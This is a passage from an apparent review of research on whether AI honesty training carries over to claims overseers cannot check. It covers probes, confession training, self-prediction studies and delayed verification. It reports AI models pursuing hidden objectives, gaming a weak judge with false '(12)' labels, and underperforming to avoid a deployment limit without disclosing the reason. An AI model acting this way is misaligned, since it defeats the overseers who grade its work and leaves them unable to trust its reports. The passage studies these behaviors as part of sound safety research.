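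Both kinds of method do well on standard benchmarks. Canavan and colleagues suspected these benchmarks were too easy, so they built datasets with three difficulties that real tasks often have.

**Methods can follow a feature that is more conspicuous than truth.** The researchers paired a right and a wrong solution to each of many grade-school math problems and had a character in the prompt agree with one of the two at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points and a different verb tense by less than 2, presumably because these features are less conspicuous to models. When the prompt asked whether statements from a political fact-checking site were accurate, nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy.

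The methods had to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones after training almost entirely on safe ones. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing gets 0.5. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, only an easy-to-hard probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87, while the same method scored 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter model.

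The researchers mixed math solutions with political value judgments, which have no correct answer. A good method would produce confident judgments on the math and noncommittal ones on the politics. Some methods ranked the math solutions well, with scores above 0.8, but all of them produced about equally confident judgments on the politics.

No method performed reliably well on any of these three difficulties. Combining the two kinds of method, or pooling many probes, helped only in some cases.

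The 0.87 is still encouraging. That probe had learned only from statements about which of two numbers is larger, yet it could pick out malicious code, so what a probe learns from trivial claims can sometimes transfer to a very different task. The results on questions with no answer are more worrying, because an honest model should admit that it can't answer them. The results show how easily a method can learn the wrong rule, and a developer without labels for the hard task would have no way to notice. They don't show that honesty trained by reinforcement learning would fail in the same way, because Canavan and colleagues tested probes and prompts on models that had no further training and weren't allowed to reason before answering, and some of their mixtures are artificial.

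### Training models to confess

People can also train a model to admit what it did wrong. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In half of them, the model answers a school-level question wrongly, then says the answer was false when the user asks whether it was true. They then gave the model long tasks with secret instructions. In one, a travel assistant had to book only American Airlines flights, however expensive, without disclosing this.

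The original model always denied having a secret objective. The fine-tuned model almost always admitted having one, and confessed at most 1% of the time when it had none. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task. When the researchers supplied a harmless cover story, the model used it in only 10% to 32% of interrogations. The fine-tuned model still pursued the secret objectives about as successfully as the original.

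This is the most encouraging result on transfer so far, because the model was trained to admit quiz mistakes and then also disclosed something it had been told to hide. But the secret was written in its prompt, so it only had to repeat what it could read. Asking whether it had done harm also worked less well than asking directly about a hidden objective. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It reports attempts to get confessions from fourteen models with implanted quirks, and the confession rates varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. A control model "confessed", in specific and sinister terms, to a goal that matched none of the quirks.

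OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training with a separate reward for honesty. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a user, it receives another message requesting a report. In the report, the model lists what the answer should have achieved, judges whether it did, and notes any doubts. A reward model scores the report for accuracy and completeness. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

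The model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases, averaged over tests designed to provoke bad behavior. That is a share of all answers, including those where the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of them, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its misbehavior. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed cases to confusion, such as over ambiguous instructions, rather than to concealment. That is reassuring, but it also means that the tests may have contained little deliberate lying for the training to remove.

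A more informative experiment used a weak judge to grade both the answer and the report. The model had to alternate sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge caught fewer and fewer errors. Over the same period, the reports improved until they disclosed nearly all of the model's failures, even though the judge grading them was just as easy to fool.

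*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why honesty can earn more reward even when the judge can be fooled. Suppose a false report fools the judge half the time. Honesty still earns more if the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time, and it usually will, because checking one admitted fault is much easier than searching for all the possible ones. If a model confesses that a particular sentence is too long, for example, anyone can count the words. A report that all is well can't be checked this way, and neither can a claim that a program is correct, because the judge would have to rule out every possible fault.

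The argument fails when the judge would never have found the fault. A false claim that the work has no faults is then as hard to check as the work itself. Suppose a judge would notice a subtle fault only 2% of the time, but would misunderstand an honest explanation of it 10% of the time. Denying the fault succeeds 98% of the time and admitting it 90%, so training favors denial.

A partial answer may be to penalize exposed denials more heavily. In OpenAI's example, confessing becomes the better choice if a denial that the judge exposes loses more than 4 points. Giving the judge more computing time would also help, especially if the model can't predict what the judge will notice. Neither change works if the judge has no chance of noticing, in which case honesty depends on whether confessing has become a habit. Barak and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that a model may answer questions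 honestly but leave out what nobody thought to ask about.

In their follow-up tests, training generally made the model more likely to say that its bad behavior had broken a requirement. An exception was a test in which the prompt said developers wouldn't deploy a model that scored above 50%. The trained model often admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit. It is much harder for an overseer to check why a model gave an answer than whether the answer is wrong.

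### Claims about the model itself

A model's motives and tendencies are a hard case for transfer, because the model may not know them. In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* with nine evaluations of behavior and twelve models. One evaluation measured, for each school or university subject, how often a model drops a correct answer when the user pushes back. They asked each model to predict its own rates, then correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions matched the pattern of the measured rates perfectly, and 0 would mean no relation.

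| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| Its own account, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own account, with its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Its own account, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its account of "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' accounts of themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
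| Other models' actual behavior | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself gave no better predictions than asking it about AI systems in general, and the largest models did no better at this than small ones. The one reliable effect of the word "you" was that models predicted a rate of harmful behaviors about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behavior. The models got better at the kind of prediction they had practiced but did not improve broadly at other kinds. The fine-tuning also changed the models' behavior, so their predictions partly reflected how they had behaved before it.

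Even if a model's habit of saying what it believes carried over perfectly, these claims wouldn't be reliable, because the belief is mostly a general picture of AI assistants. Honesty training seems more likely to reduce the flattering shift. Confessions have a better basis than predictions, because a model reporting on its last answer can reread it. The comparison is less clear for longer tasks, because the models saw only the opening situation and had to guess how it would develop.

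### Whether text can reveal honesty

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, argue that an overseer who sees only text should not expect honesty trained on checkable claims to carry over to the rest. They asked small models from four families how confident they were in their answers. In pairs of one correct answer and one fabrication, the fabrication had the higher stated confidence 64 to 72% of the time.

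The finding probably depends a lot on the questions. Confidence peaked on questions about plausible things that don't exist, such as a syndrome with an invented name, which were included to provoke fabrication. On the more ordinary questions that Liu and Wang used, an untrained model's confidence was a slightly better guide than chance. Even inverted confidence could be useful if the inversion were stable, because an overseer could trust the less confident answer and be right 64 to 72% of the time.

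Mason and Anand also offer two proofs. One concerns a question such as "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" An honest model should report the conclusion if the study exists and abstain if it doesn't. But a model whose response depends only on the question must behave the same way whether or not the study exists, so it can't report a conclusion more than half the time when the study exists and abstain more than half the time when it doesn't.

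The proof's logic is valid, but its conclusion depends entirely on the assumption. A model's response also depends on its training data, which would have been different if the study had existed. The proof therefore applies only to studies too obscure to have left any trace in that data.

In the other proof, the model can read retrieved documents, which can differ between the worlds. The overseer lacks the resources to check the answer, so it gives the same reward in both. Mason and Anand conclude that training can't teach the model to answer in one world and abstain in the other. The equal rewards do follow, much as in Moya and colleagues' proof about verifiers, but the conclusion also assumes that the model learns how to treat this case only from rewards in this case. Rewards for checked answers change the same weights, so a model that has learned from them to abstain when its documents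 contain nothing relevant could do the same here.

The proof therefore assumes that transfer doesn't happen, so it can't be evidence against transfer. Mason and Anand limit their argument to checking answers after deployment and exclude retraining for honesty.

Their practical proposal is more useful. They want developers to release a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities were as it chose each word. Given a correct answer and a fabrication, this measure identifies the fabrication about 76% of the time. When an overseer could verify only 10% of answers, choosing those answers with the measure raised accuracy from 75.8% to 81.7%, while choosing the longest answers raised it to 79.2%. The measure fails on citations, which models invent fluently. It could also stop working if developers trained models against it, as happened with lie detectors in some of Cundy and Gleave's experiments.

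### Letting later events decide

Many claims that nobody can check today have consequences that people can check later, so some alignment researchers suggest judging claims by those consequences, as science and markets often do. Suppose a model says that a bridge's bearings are corroding. Inspectors will open the bearings next year. A forecaster, which can be another model, gives corrosion a 10% chance before reading the claim and 60% after. If the inspectors find corrosion, the claim scores log(0.6/0.1), or about 1.8. If they don't, it scores log(0.4/0.9), or about −0.8. Peer prediction uses a similar formula, but here the score depends on the bearings instead of another model's answer, so a false belief that all the models share earns no reward.

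Because a year is a long time to wait for a reward, developers could instead reward the model immediately for changing the forecast, but the forecaster would then be another judge for the model to persuade. Some consequences are also misleading, since bearings can corrode for reasons unrelated to the model's argument. Many claims, such as why a long-dead engineer chose an arch, may never have observable consequences.

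Waiting for events to settle claims may be too slow for training, but it would be a good test of transfer. Researchers could collect 500 claims that a model holds with 80% confidence and that no one can check yet. If events later settled 200 of them, about 160 true claims would show that the model's calibration had carried over to claims its overseer couldn't check, while only 110 would show that it hadn't. The researchers would need to compare the result with the model's record on checkable claims of similar difficulty. They would also need to keep the plan from the model, because a model that expects events to settle a claim may treat it as checkable.
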